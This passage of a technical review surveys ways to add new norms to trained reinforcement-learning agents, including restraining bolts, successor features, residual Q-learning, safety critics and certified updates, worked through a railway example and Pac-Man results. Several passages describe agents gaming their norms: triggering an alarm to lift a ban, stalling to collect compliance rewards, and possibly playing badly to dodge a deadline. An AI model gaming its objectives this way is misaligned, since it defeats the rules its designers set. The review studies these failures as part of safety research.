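For a fixed policy, the value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their values, so Q − wD is exactly the old policy's Q-function for a task that includes the penalty. Acting greedily on it is one step of policy improvement, and the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one on the penalised task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) point out in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that agents reach an optimal policy by alternating such steps with fresh evaluations of the current policy. A single step may therefore not produce an optimal policy.

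Suppose that at A the agent can climb a fence and reach the goal immediately for a reward of 9.5, and that the new rule forbids both climbing and crossing. The old policy would climb the fence if it reached A, so "long" now has a task value of 8.55 and a violation value of 0.9. "Short" still has a task value of 9 and a violation value of 0.9. The penalty is the same for both, so the agent takes "short" whatever the weight. At M it then crosses if the weight is below 10 and waits forever if it is above. No weight produces the right plan, which is to go the long way and stay off the fence.

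A second round fixes this. With a weight of 20, the improved policy waits at M and no longer climbs the fence at A. Under this policy, the values are 0 for "short" and 8.1 for "long", so the next greedy step correctly chooses "long". But the designer must relearn both value functions for the improved policy.

The two value functions also have to describe the same policy. Suppose the designer trains a separate agent only to avoid violations. In the original railway task, that agent would wait at M, so its violation value for "short" is 0. Subtracting its violation values from the old task values leaves 9 for "short" and 8.1 for "long", and an agent using these values gets stuck at M, as it did with the filter. The combined values include the reward for crossing but not the violation, because the violation values come from an agent that never crosses.

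Large weights also magnify errors. With a weight of 20, an error of 0.05 in a violation value shifts the combined value by 1, which is more than the original gap of 0.9 between the two routes.

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by comparing violation values first and using task values only to break ties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses this kind of lexicographic selection. The thesis also describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms. If an emergency lifted the ban on crossing and the agent could set off the alarm itself, setting it off would have a violation value of 0, so a penalty on violations would give the agent no reason not to do it.

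### Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) builds a full method on violation values. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent has several reward signals instead of one. The paper's Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts treat each norm as a separate objective and let the designer rank the norms, whereas earlier restraining bolts relied on hand-tuned rewards.

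The designer writes each norm as a violation specification, a temporal-logic formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. For the railway, the formula is F crossed ("eventually crossed"). A contrary-to-duty obligation can be written the same way. For example, if a merchant that is attacked in a dangerous area must hand over its goods, the violation is being attacked there and not handing them over.

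AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why the researchers punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. A car that must stop for pedestrians complies automatically when there are none. If it earned a reward for complying, it could collect more by prolonging its journey on empty roads.

As with shields, an automaton for each formula becomes part of the agent's state. The automaton resets after a violation, so the agent is also penalised for later ones. The agent learns one Q-function for its task and one for each norm, with a reward of −1 for each violation. During training, it follows the policy that maximises the weighted sum of these Q-functions.

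To find the weights, the method first runs convex hull value iteration, which calculates the expected violations and task return of every policy that is best for some choice of weights. It then picks the policy with the fewest discounted violations of the top-ranked norm, breaking ties by each lower-ranked norm in turn and finally by task return. A linear programme then finds the smallest weights that make this policy better than all the others.

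On the railway, the long route has no violations and a return of 8.1, while crossing has 0.9 violations and a return of 9. If the agent always starts at S, a weight just above 1 is enough. If it can also start at M, the weight has to be just above 10. Neufeld and colleagues recommend checking only the possible starting states, because this makes the linear programme much smaller. However, an agent with a weight of 1.01 would cross if it unexpectedly ended up at M.

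They prove that a policy optimal for every norm at once minimises the discounted number of violations of each. Such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. This condition can fail when norms conflict, but a policy that respects the ranking always exists, and an agent that learns optimally with the calculated weights will find it. Because the guarantee concerns discounted violations, later violations count for less. With γ = 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for less than one violation today.

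The researchers tested the method on the travelling merchant, who collects wood and ore to sell at a market:

- In the first test, reaching the market before sunset outranked staying out of dangerous areas, but the only way there led through one. With only the ban on danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it went through the unavoidable area and then avoided a second one, although the dangerous path offered more resources.
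- In the second test, the environment pushed the merchant towards the market. It handed over its goods when attacked in the first dangerous area, as the contrary-to-duty obligation required, and avoided the second.
- The third test banned cutting wood but, from step 15, permitted it if the merchant had none. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second and then obeyed the ban.

In the first test, the calculated weights were 15.5 for the deadline norm and 57.5 for the danger norm, even though the deadline ranked higher. The deadline probably needs less weight because reaching the market also earns the merchant its ordinary reward. A norm's weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

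Calculating the weights for that test took about 2.5 hours on one processor core. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, reaching up to 95 trillion with five actions and 20 states. Value iteration also uses transition probabilities, and a designer who has them could plan a permitted route directly. Neufeld and colleagues describe the computational demands as steep and regard extending the method to deep networks as a major next step.

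### Can norms be switched on and off after training?

AIhub lists "deactivating" and "reactivating" norms among the method's advantages. To suspend a norm, the designer sets its weight to 0 without changing the Q-functions. This works because the penalties have their own Q-functions, whereas a single Q-function cannot be split into reward and penalty. The designer may have to solve the linear programme again, but does not have to repeat the convex hull calculation.

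The claim covers only norms that already have a Q-function. If nobody thought of the railway rule before training, it has no Q-function to switch on, and the state may lack the automaton needed to detect violations.

Even for a norm the agent has learned, switching may not give the best behaviour. Suppose the railway agent trained with the rule in force and a weight of 20. It takes the long route and would wait at M, so its values are:

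| State and action | Task value | Violation value |
|---|---|---|
| S, short | 0 | 0 |
| S, long | 8.1 | 0 |
| M, cross | 10 | 1 |
| M, wait | 0 | 0 |

If the designer suspends the rule, an agent at M crosses immediately. An agent at S still takes the long route, because its task value for "short" is still based on waiting at M. It earns 8.1 when it could earn 9. Suspending the rule therefore changes only one of the two decisions that depended on it, though switching it back on restores the trained behaviour exactly.

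The designer could instead train each Q-function to be optimal for its own objective. Suspending the rule would then work, because the task values would be 9 and 8.1. But with the rule in force, the agent would take "short" and get stuck, because the violation values would again be calculated for an agent that waits.

The merchant's third test does not expose this problem, because whether to cut a tree is mostly a local decision and the permission took effect when the merchant was about to reach one. A harder test would suspend a norm that had made the agent choose a different route many steps earlier. The convex hull contains the best policy for each choice of positive weights, so an agent that stored the whole hull could handle such cases, but only in tasks small enough to compute it.

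### Successor features

Successor features are a more general way to keep the parts of a value function separate. Barreto and colleagues describe each transition by a list of features φ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ · **w**. The successor features ψ of an action are the expected discounted totals of these features under a given policy. The policy's Q-values for any weights are then

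$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

A violation value is one component of the successor features ψ. If the features are task reward and violations, "short" has ψ = (9, 0.9) under the old railway policy. Weighting these by (1, −20) gives −9, as in the first table.

The method also stores several policies. In generalised policy improvement, the agent evaluates all of them with the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

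$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

This can solve the fence problem. Suppose the designer also kept a cautious policy that takes the long route and stays off the fence. Its value for "long" is 8.1, with no violations. With a weight of 20, 8.1 is the highest value at S, so the agent takes the long route. At A, it continues to B instead of climbing.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state. If the value estimates are off by at most ε, the policy can fall short of this by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A second theorem bounds how far the policy is from optimal, based on how close the new weights are to those of a task the agent has already solved. This bound is very loose for large penalties. If the agent has solved only the original railway task, adding a penalty of 20 gives a bound of about 4,000, although no plan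 can earn more than 10. In practice, the first guarantee is useful if one of the stored policies already obeys the rule and performs well.

In their main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others. Across 250 tasks, the value of each type of object changed at random. An earlier method for reusing policies achieved about twice the average return of Q-learning, and successor features achieved more than twice the return of that method. The agents kept learning during each task, so these results do not isolate the effect of recombination. A second experiment comes closer to isolating it, because a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others without learning a policy for any of them.

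*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the earlier guarantees to rewards that are not exact combinations of the features. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) studies which policies to store so that the agent can behave optimally on new tasks. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds explicit safety constraints and estimates the weight on violations automatically. In simulations, its agent visited unsafe states less often than agents using competing methods.

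### Adding Q-functions from different agents

Successor features evaluate the same policy on every objective. It would be more convenient to train one agent for the task and another for the rule, then add their Q-functions. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, study when this works. They average the optimal Q-functions of two maximum-entropy agents:

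$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(Q_1^*(s,a) + Q_2^*(s,a)\bigr).$$

They prove that this average is never below the true optimal value for the averaged rewards, but it can be too high by an amount that depends on how much the two policies disagree in later states. They measure disagreement with the Rényi divergence, which is 0 for identical policies and infinite for policies that share no actions. A similar bound limits how much reward the combined policy loses. Deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, and there is no guarantee without the bonus for randomness.

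Suppose one railway agent has learned the original task and another has learned only to avoid a penalty of 20 for crossing. At M, the first crosses 65% of the time and the second almost never does. They disagree again at every step spent waiting there, so the bound allows the combined value of "short" to be too high by about 9.4. The combined agent takes "short" 66% of the time and then waits at M for about 16,000 steps on average. An agent trained on the averaged rewards would take the long route 98% of the time.

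The method did much better on a real robot arm, where it combined a policy that had learned to stack Lego blocks with one that had learned to avoid an obstacle. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle every time and succeeded in three of its ten trials. The avoidance policy alone never stacked the blocks, but the combined policy succeeded every time without a collision. The avoidance policy had also earned rewards for moving towards the target block, so both policies already moved the arm in the same direction. The rule-following agent in the railway example is not rewarded for choosing a route that leads to a destination.

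### Residual Q-learning

Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, avoid this problem by learning the new value function with the old policy taken into account. They need the old policy's action probabilities, but not its rewards or Q-function. If both the old and new policies have the standard amount of randomness, the residual Q-function satisfies

$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \log \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,e^{Q_R(s',a')},$$

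where $r_R$ is the added reward or penalty. The new policy multiplies each old probability by $e^{Q_R(s,a)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The original reward drops out because the logarithm of an action's probability already reflects the action's value relative to the state's value. The log-policy reward is useful for the same reason. If the old policy is a true maximum-entropy optimum and the agent learns $Q_R$ exactly, the new policy is optimal for the original reward plus the added one.

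With a penalty of 20 for crossing, the railway gives:

| State and action | Old probability | Residual Q-value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, short | 78.4% | −9.39 | 0.03% |
| S, long | 21.6% | 0 | 99.97% |
| M, cross | 64.8% | −20 | 0.005% |
| M, wait | 35.2% | −9.39 | 99.995% |

The residual value of "short" is low because an agent at M must either incur the penalty or keep choosing an action to which the old policy gave low probability. The method therefore finds the long route without using the fact that the goal is worth 10. It does need the size of the penalty relative to the old policy's randomness, so in practice the designer tunes a weight.

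Learning $Q_R$ usually requires more reinforcement learning, though the old policy does not change. Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had learned to park and then had to avoid touching the lines of the parking space. The share of episodes without a violation rose from 58% to 96%, while the success rate stayed at about 99%. A policy trained directly on both rewards reached only 74%, which the researchers attribute to approximation errors.

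In a motorway task, the car had to prefer the rightmost lane. This experiment also tested searching ahead with a perfect simulator instead of training. Both methods moved the car's average position from about halfway across the road to almost entirely in the right lane, with little change in its success rate.

They also tried estimating the combined values by summing separate Q-functions for the original and added rewards, as in the previous method. In the parking task, this "greedy" version completed fewer tasks and committed far more violations than residual Q-learning, which supports the argument that the new values should account for the old policy's preferences at future steps.

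The method is only as good as the old policy's probabilities in the states the agent reaches under the new rule. When the parking policy was a mediocre imitation of another agent, residual Q-learning raised violation-free episodes only from 11% to 66%. A greedy railway policy would be worse still, because it gives "long" a probability of 0, which multiplication cannot change.

*Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the extra training with online planning for continuous actions, and *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to policy-gradient methods. Other researchers learn the added reward from people. *MEReQ* (2024) infers it from human interventions, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the agent a reward of −1 whenever someone presses an emergency stop.

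### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the chance of a future failure and blocks actions above a threshold, so the designer does not have to weigh failures against reward. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train one with the equation

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\bigr],$$

where I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. If every sampled action exceeds the threshold, the agent takes the least risky one. In their experiments, this usually steadied the robot but stopped it from earning much more reward in that episode.

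When $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ = 0.9, discounting reduces the value of a guaranteed failure 29 steps away to 0.047, which is low enough to be allowed under a threshold of 0.05.

The critic's estimates depend on what the agent does next. Srinivasan and colleagues found that data from reckless early policies can make cautious actions look dangerous, because a reckless action often follows. They therefore train the critic on an agent whose actions it already restricts. For the railway, such a critic would correctly rate "short" as safe, since the agent can wait at M, but the finished policy would get stuck there. A critic trained on the old policy would block "short", but only because the agent goes on to cross under that policy.

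They prove that the critic keeps the risk of failure within the threshold if its estimates are exact, its training data covers everything the agent meets later, a safe action always exists, and every possible transition to a failure has at least some minimum probability. In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell in about 5% of episodes, a third as often as without the critic. With the critic, a robot hand dropped a cube less often but was worse at turning it. In all these tests, the critic was trained first and the policy then learned the new task with the critic limiting its actions, which is the reverse of adding a critic to a finished policy.

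*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a policy trained and deployed with the same suitable safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the constraints. A policy trained without the filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions, so it matters whether the filter is added before or after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns to avoid situations in which the filter would intervene.

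A separately trained critic may also have little training data on the actions it has to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a critic trained only on data from a safe policy that never grasps a bag. Such data rarely shows what happens when a robot drags the bag across the table, which the task policy may propose. *FAITH* (2026) trains a second policy to find low-harm actions for the critic's targets, but describes the result as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

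*Recovery RL* (2020) switches to a separate recovery policy when a violation is likely. It balanced successes against violations 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best methods across six simulated tasks, and three times as efficiently on a physical robot. A recovery policy for the railway would need a way out of M, but there is none under the new rule.

### Switching between two policies

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, leave both policies intact and train an "orchestrator" to choose between them at each step. One policy maximises the task reward. The other follows a reward inferred from demonstrations of acceptable behaviour. The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that chooses between options according to a few features of the situation. For each choice it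 receives

$$\lambda\bigl(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\bigl(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\bigr),$$

where C marks the constrained policy, R the reward-maximising one, and λ the importance of the constraint.

They tested it on Pac-Man with the norm against eating ghosts. The reward-maximising policy scored 1,676 points on average, while the constrained policy scored 1,269 and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. With λ at 0.215 or below, the combined agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A designer would therefore find it hard to reach a compromise by adjusting λ. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cautions against calling the constrained policy "moral", since not eating ghosts is presumably its only ethical feature.

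For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward-maximising policy otherwise. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to interpret. Switching this late works in Pac-Man because ghosts stay scared for only 40 frames, but on the railway, switching at M would be too late.

The orchestrator can switch earlier if its features distinguish S from other states. Suppose the constrained policy's value function also assigns 10 to the goal, but the policy waits at M. "Short" then scores 9(1 − λ) and "long" scores 8.1, so the orchestrator chooses the long route whenever λ is above 0.1. But each value function estimates the return if its own policy stays in control, and the orchestrator may switch again at the next step.

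## When does a new constraint require further training?

A new constraint requires further training when it makes one of the agent's earlier choices wrong and the designer has no model for working out a better one. An action filter is enough if the agent's best permitted action still leads to a good outcome. If it doesn't, a shield or planner can use a model of where actions lead to find a detour. Without such a model, training has to update the learned values or the policy so that earlier choices account for the constraint, as they already do for rewards.

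### How renewed training changes earlier choices

Suppose the designer removes "cross" from the options at M and restarts Q-learning from the trained values, with a learning rate of 1. Waiting is now the only action at M, so each wait multiplies its value by 0.9. Whenever the agent takes "short", the value of that action becomes 0.9 times the current value of waiting:

| Waits at M so far | Q(M, wait) | Q(S, short) after the next trip |
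|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 3.14 | 2.82 |

After a single wait, another trip lowers the value of "short" below the long route's 8.1, and the agent switches to the long route. The designer has to end each episode after a fixed number of steps, because otherwise an agent could wait at M forever and never return to S.

With a learning rate of α, each wait multiplies the value by 1 − α(1 − γ). For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the value falls by 0.1% per update and takes about 690 updates to halve.

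The designer may not need to collect new experience. If the replay memory contains a trip to M and a wait there, replaying those two transitions with "cross" excluded from the targets produces the same values. But the agent also needs a reasonable value for the long route. If it had never tried that route, Q(S, long) would still be 0. The value of "short" would approach 0 without ever falling below it, so a purely greedy agent would never switch.

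Further training also overwrites the agent's earlier values. If someone removes the rule when "short" has a value of 7.29, the agent keeps taking the long route until exploration leads it back to M. A designer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the old table or network. In a neural network, the updates for M may also change the values of unrelated states.

### Restraining bolts and procrastination

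Removing an action works for a flat ban, but not for a contrary-to-duty obligation or a situation in which every action breaks some norm. Researchers can instead change the rewards and let the agent learn the consequences. A restraining bolt does this by pairing temporal-logic formulas with extra rewards, which the agent earns whenever its history so far satisfies the corresponding formula.

Under conditional norms, this may lead the agent to put off finishing its task, like the car that could earn more reward by staying on empty roads.

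Suppose the railway agent earns a bonus c for every step on which it doesn't cross, until it reaches the goal. The long route is then worth 8.1 + 2.71c, crossing is worth 9 + c, and waiting at M forever is worth 10c. The agent still crosses if c is below about 0.53, and it does best by waiting at M as long as it can if c is above about 1.11.

The designer can at least choose a bonus between those limits. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives an example in which no bonus works. A merchant under attack by bandits can fight its way out, collect ore and wood for 50 points each, and sell each for 100 points at a market. The norm forbids cutting wood. With γ = 0.9, the bonus has to exceed 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1, to outweigh the profit from the wood. But with any bonus above 60.0, the merchant earns more by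 staying with the bandits and making 15 failed attempts to escape.

A normative restraining bolt penalises violations instead. In the merchant's case, any penalty above 103.1 works, because staying with the bandits no longer earns anything. To encode an exception, the designer adds a second formula with an equal reward, which cancels the penalty when the exception applies.

Agents with ordinary normative restraining bolts have to train again whenever the norms change, according to Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*. The 2024 study trained the agent for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms. It set the penalties by trial and error, unlike the later ordered version.

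### Constrained optimisation

In constrained optimisation, the designer chooses a limit on violations instead of a penalty, and training finds the penalty. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy, C(π) its expected discounted number of violations, and d the permitted number. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it with a step size η:

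$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

The multiplier therefore acts as a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare.

For the railway, let d = 0 and η = 0.5. The old policy has 0.9 discounted violations, so each update raises λ by 0.45, from 0 to 1.35 after three updates. Crossing is then worth 9 − 0.9 × 1.35 = 7.785, so the agent takes the long route. The violations stop, so λ stays at 1.35, which is too low to keep an agent that starts at M from crossing.

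A limit above zero is harder to meet exactly. With d = 0.45, the best permitted policy takes the short route half the time, for an average return of 8.55. A deterministic agent can't do this. It always takes the short route when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1, so training alternates between the two.

The agent also breaks the rule while λ is still rising. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, object that such methods assume an agent can learn to be safe by experiencing violations, even though those violations may be unacceptable where safety is critical. An action filter can prevent violations during training, but it can make learning harder. When a filter replaces several different unsafe actions with the same safe one, they all lead to the same outcome, so the agent gets little information about how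 to improve its proposals.

AutoSafe, the method developed by Cao and colleagues, gradually blends the policy's proposed action with that of a safe controller. If the policy proposes steering 10 degrees to the right and the safe controller would steer 10 degrees to the left, a safety weight of 0.25 gives 5 degrees to the right. The weight rises towards 1 as the danger grows, which also reduces the random variation in the agent's actions. Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe was as safe as standard filters in simulation and matched or beat other safe-learning methods in task performance. They also trained it on a physical cart that balances a pole. The method needs a reliable safe controller and continuous actions, because discrete choices such as "cross" and "wait" can't be blended.

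### Training with a normative supervisor

The normative supervisor that filtered Pac-Man's moves in earlier tests can also be used to train the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the supervisor's theorem prover to check each action during training, and penalized the agent by 1 for any action the prover showed to be forbidden. The agent learned separate Q-functions for the game and for the norm. It combined them either as a weighted sum or by putting the norm first and using the game's values to break ties.

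Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies minimise violations, because doubling every penalty does not change how the policies rank. But a designer who uses a weighted sum still has to find a large enough weight.

The first test used a maze of 5 × 3 cells with one ghost, which the norm forbade Pac-Man to eat. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

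| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm in training, plus filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Filtering an agent that had never trained with the norm reduced its wins by a third. The same filter caused no such drop in an agent trained with the norm, presumably because that agent had learned routes that the filter seldom blocked. With training alone, Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Adding the filter prevented almost all of these violations, so the two methods worked best together.

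In a larger maze with two ghosts, Pac-Man ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games with training alone, 43 with filtering alone, and 21 with both. The difference of nine between training and filtering could easily be due to chance, though Neufeld takes it as evidence that training works better. The win rate was between 90% and 92% in every case.

Training can fail to teach a norm when the agent's features omit a distinction that the norm depends on. In a further test, Neufeld added permission to eat the blue ghost, but the trained agent continued to avoid both ghosts. Its features included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colours, so it could not learn the difference. The filter had access to the colours and applied the permission correctly. When Neufeld gave the agent separate features for the two ghosts, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

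The 2022 penalty was also the same for every forbidden action, so the agent could not learn from it to prefer a lesser violation, as contrary-to-duty obligations require. Neufeld's 2024 redesign counts violations, which extends the method to more kinds of norms.

### Deep learning and the problem with strict priorities

The 2022 agent that always put the norm first failed completely in the larger maze. It stayed in its starting position, where it had no chance of eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues argue in their 2026 study that strict priority orderings have this problem in general. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk and no benefit to a lower-ranked norm or to the passenger can outweigh even a tiny increase in it.

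They replace the strict ordering with a score for comparing trained policies:

$$\frac{\text{average return}}{\text{maximum return}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\Bigl(1 - \frac{\text{violations of norm } i}{\text{maximum violations}}\Bigr),$$

where w(i) is the rank of norm i and a higher rank means a more important norm. With b = 10, each norm counts ten times as much as one a rank below it. A very large b brings back the strict ordering. In a test with two conflicting norms, raising b slightly improved compliance with the more important one and made compliance with the other much worse. The designer still has to choose b, which amounts to deciding how many minor violations equal a major one.

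An automated search uses the score to choose the penalties for training. It trains agents with different penalties and keeps the penalties whose agents score best. For each set of norms, the search ran 100 trials and averaged the scores of five policies per trial. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so the search takes about 2,500 core-hours for a set of norms that needs 20 million steps per policy. The agents learn in a simulator, but they don't need a model that predicts the results of their actions.

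The tests used Pac-Man with two ghosts and two power pellets. Besides the ban on eating ghosts, there was a conflicting norm that required Pac-Man to eat one before its score reached 100. Each result averages 20 policies, with 10,000 games for each:

| Norms | Method | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 85.2% | 3.64 | 72.7% |
| No eating ghosts | PPO | 89.2% | 0.005 | – |
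| No eating ghosts | DQN | 93.1% | 0.009 | – |
| Both norms, deadline more important | PPO | 81.7% | 1.03 | 3.6% |
| Both norms, deadline more important | DQN | 18.1% | 0.09 | 40.6% |

PPO agents handled the conflict almost ideally, usually eating one ghost in time and then no more. When the researchers added a duty to stand still after eating a ghost, PPO agents broke it only about three times in 1,000 games.

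The deep Q-network did badly with both norms. It ate a ghost in fewer than 10% of games and missed the deadline in 41%, so in at least half of its games its score never reached 100. The deadline can't expire in such a game, so the agent may have learned to avoid the norm by playing poorly, or it may have lost early.

Learning from images was harder still. Image-based agents learned the ban on eating ghosts, with about one violation per 1,000 games, but training failed on the conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment. The agent is penalized immediately for eating a ghost, but it is penalized for eating none only when the score reaches 100, long after it passed up its chances to eat one.

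### Fine-tuning a finished policy

These Pac-Man agents learned the game and the norms together. Starting from a finished policy instead can save training time, but the agent may lose skills that the new rewards don't cover. A common safeguard is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. *Plan-R1* (2025) uses this penalty when fine-tuning a driving planner that has learned to predict realistic trajectories. Fine-tuning rewards the planner for avoiding collisions, obeying speed limits and making progress, while the KL penalty keeps its driving human-like. A separate copy of the original model simulates the other road users.

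The KL penalty also preserves some of the behaviour that the designer wants to remove. Suppose the designer starts with the maximum-entropy railway policy, which takes "short" 78% of the time, and trains it further with a penalty for crossing and a KL penalty of weight 1. The best new policy is the same as in residual Q-learning. With a crossing penalty of 1 instead of 20, the agent still takes "short" 61% of the time.

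Fine-tuning can also concentrate on situations where the agent breaks the rule. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) describes a method that starts some training episodes in areas where the agent previously violated a behavioural preference, and the rest from the usual starting states. The share of restarts in those areas shrinks over time. For the railway, restarting at M would quickly lower the value of waiting, but only episodes that start at S could then change the choice of route. In tests on locomotion, navigation and power networks, the method improved performance and reduced the experience agents needed. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state.

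*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a policy on plans that comply with the norms. The plans come from the same kind of planner that produces policy fixes. In a poster abstract, Lopez-Miguel describes the method as reinforcement learning from demonstrations. A demonstration can teach the railway agent to take the long route directly, without waiting for the value of "short" to fall. But if nothing makes the planner head for the goal, its plans will take "short" and then wait, and the agent will learn that instead.

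Neufeld and colleagues compare their own results with those that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported for Pac-Man. "One ghost permitted" means that Pac-Man could eat the blue ghost but not the orange one:

| Method | Wins, no ghosts permitted | Violations per game | Wins, one ghost permitted | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes | 88% | 0.19 | 74% | 0.05 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 0.06 | 88% | 0.03 |
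| Normative restraining bolts, PPO | 89% | 0.005 | 88% | 0.024 |
| Normative restraining bolts, DQN | 93% | 0.009 | 90% | 0.053 |

With training, agents violated the full ban at most a third as often as they did with policy fixes. When one ghost was permitted, training mainly increased the number of games won. The restraining bolts used more training steps, but each OFTEN-DEEPRL step took longer because of the planning. OFTEN-DEEPRL also needs a logical model of the environment and covers only maintenance obligations. All of these trained agents still committed some violations, so none can guarantee compliance.

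### Certified updates

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a method that guarantees further training will not undo a rule the agent already follows. The method sets a fixed range around the current value of each network parameter, then proves that every network within those ranges picks a safe action in every state that matters. Further training can use any gradient-based method, as long as it moves parameters back to the edge of their range whenever they leave it.

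The proof checks whether the n safe actions in a state have a total probability above n/(n + 1). If they do, at least one of them has a probability above 1/(n + 1). The unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. To check this for every parameter setting in the box, the method uses interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on the network's outputs when its parameters can vary over a range.

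This method doesn't add a new rule to a trained policy. The original railway agent crosses at M, so no box around its parameters can pass the test, and the method stops. The designer would first have to train the agent not to cross, and could then use the certificate to preserve that behaviour while the agent learned something else. The guarantee also assumes a finite task, a list of every unsafe action in every state, at least one safe action in each state, and an agent that always takes its most probable action.

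In one experiment, agents learned to cross a frozen 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes, then trained on a second grid with the holes in different places. The comparison included elastic weight consolidation, a common method that discourages changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. These averages cover ten training runs:

| Further training | Reward, new grid | Reward, old grid | Safe episodes, old grid |
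|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Ordinary PPO | 1.00 | 0 | 10% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.00 | 0.30 | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 100% |

The certificate protects safety on the old task but not reward. In a second task, collecting good apples while avoiding poisoned ones, SafeAdapt's reward on the old version fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with ordinary PPO. Anisimov and colleagues also note that the box may contain no policy that performs well on the new task. On 8 × 8 frozen grids, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than it did on smaller grids, though it remained safe on the old task.

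### Training in advance for unknown constraints

A designer who expects new rules can train the agent to adapt to them later without changes to its weights. In in-context reinforcement learning, the network takes a record of its recent experience as an input, and training on many different tasks teaches it to use that record to improve. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost signal and a cost budget. The budget is another input, so a user can change it after training.

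Their method, SCARED, uses a single Lagrange multiplier for all the episodes in a task and penalises only the amount by which an episode's expected cost exceeds the budget. If the budget is 5 and three episodes have expected costs of 8, 4 and 3, the penalty applies only to the first episode's excess of 3. Without this adjustment, training would keep reducing the cost of episodes that were already within the budget.

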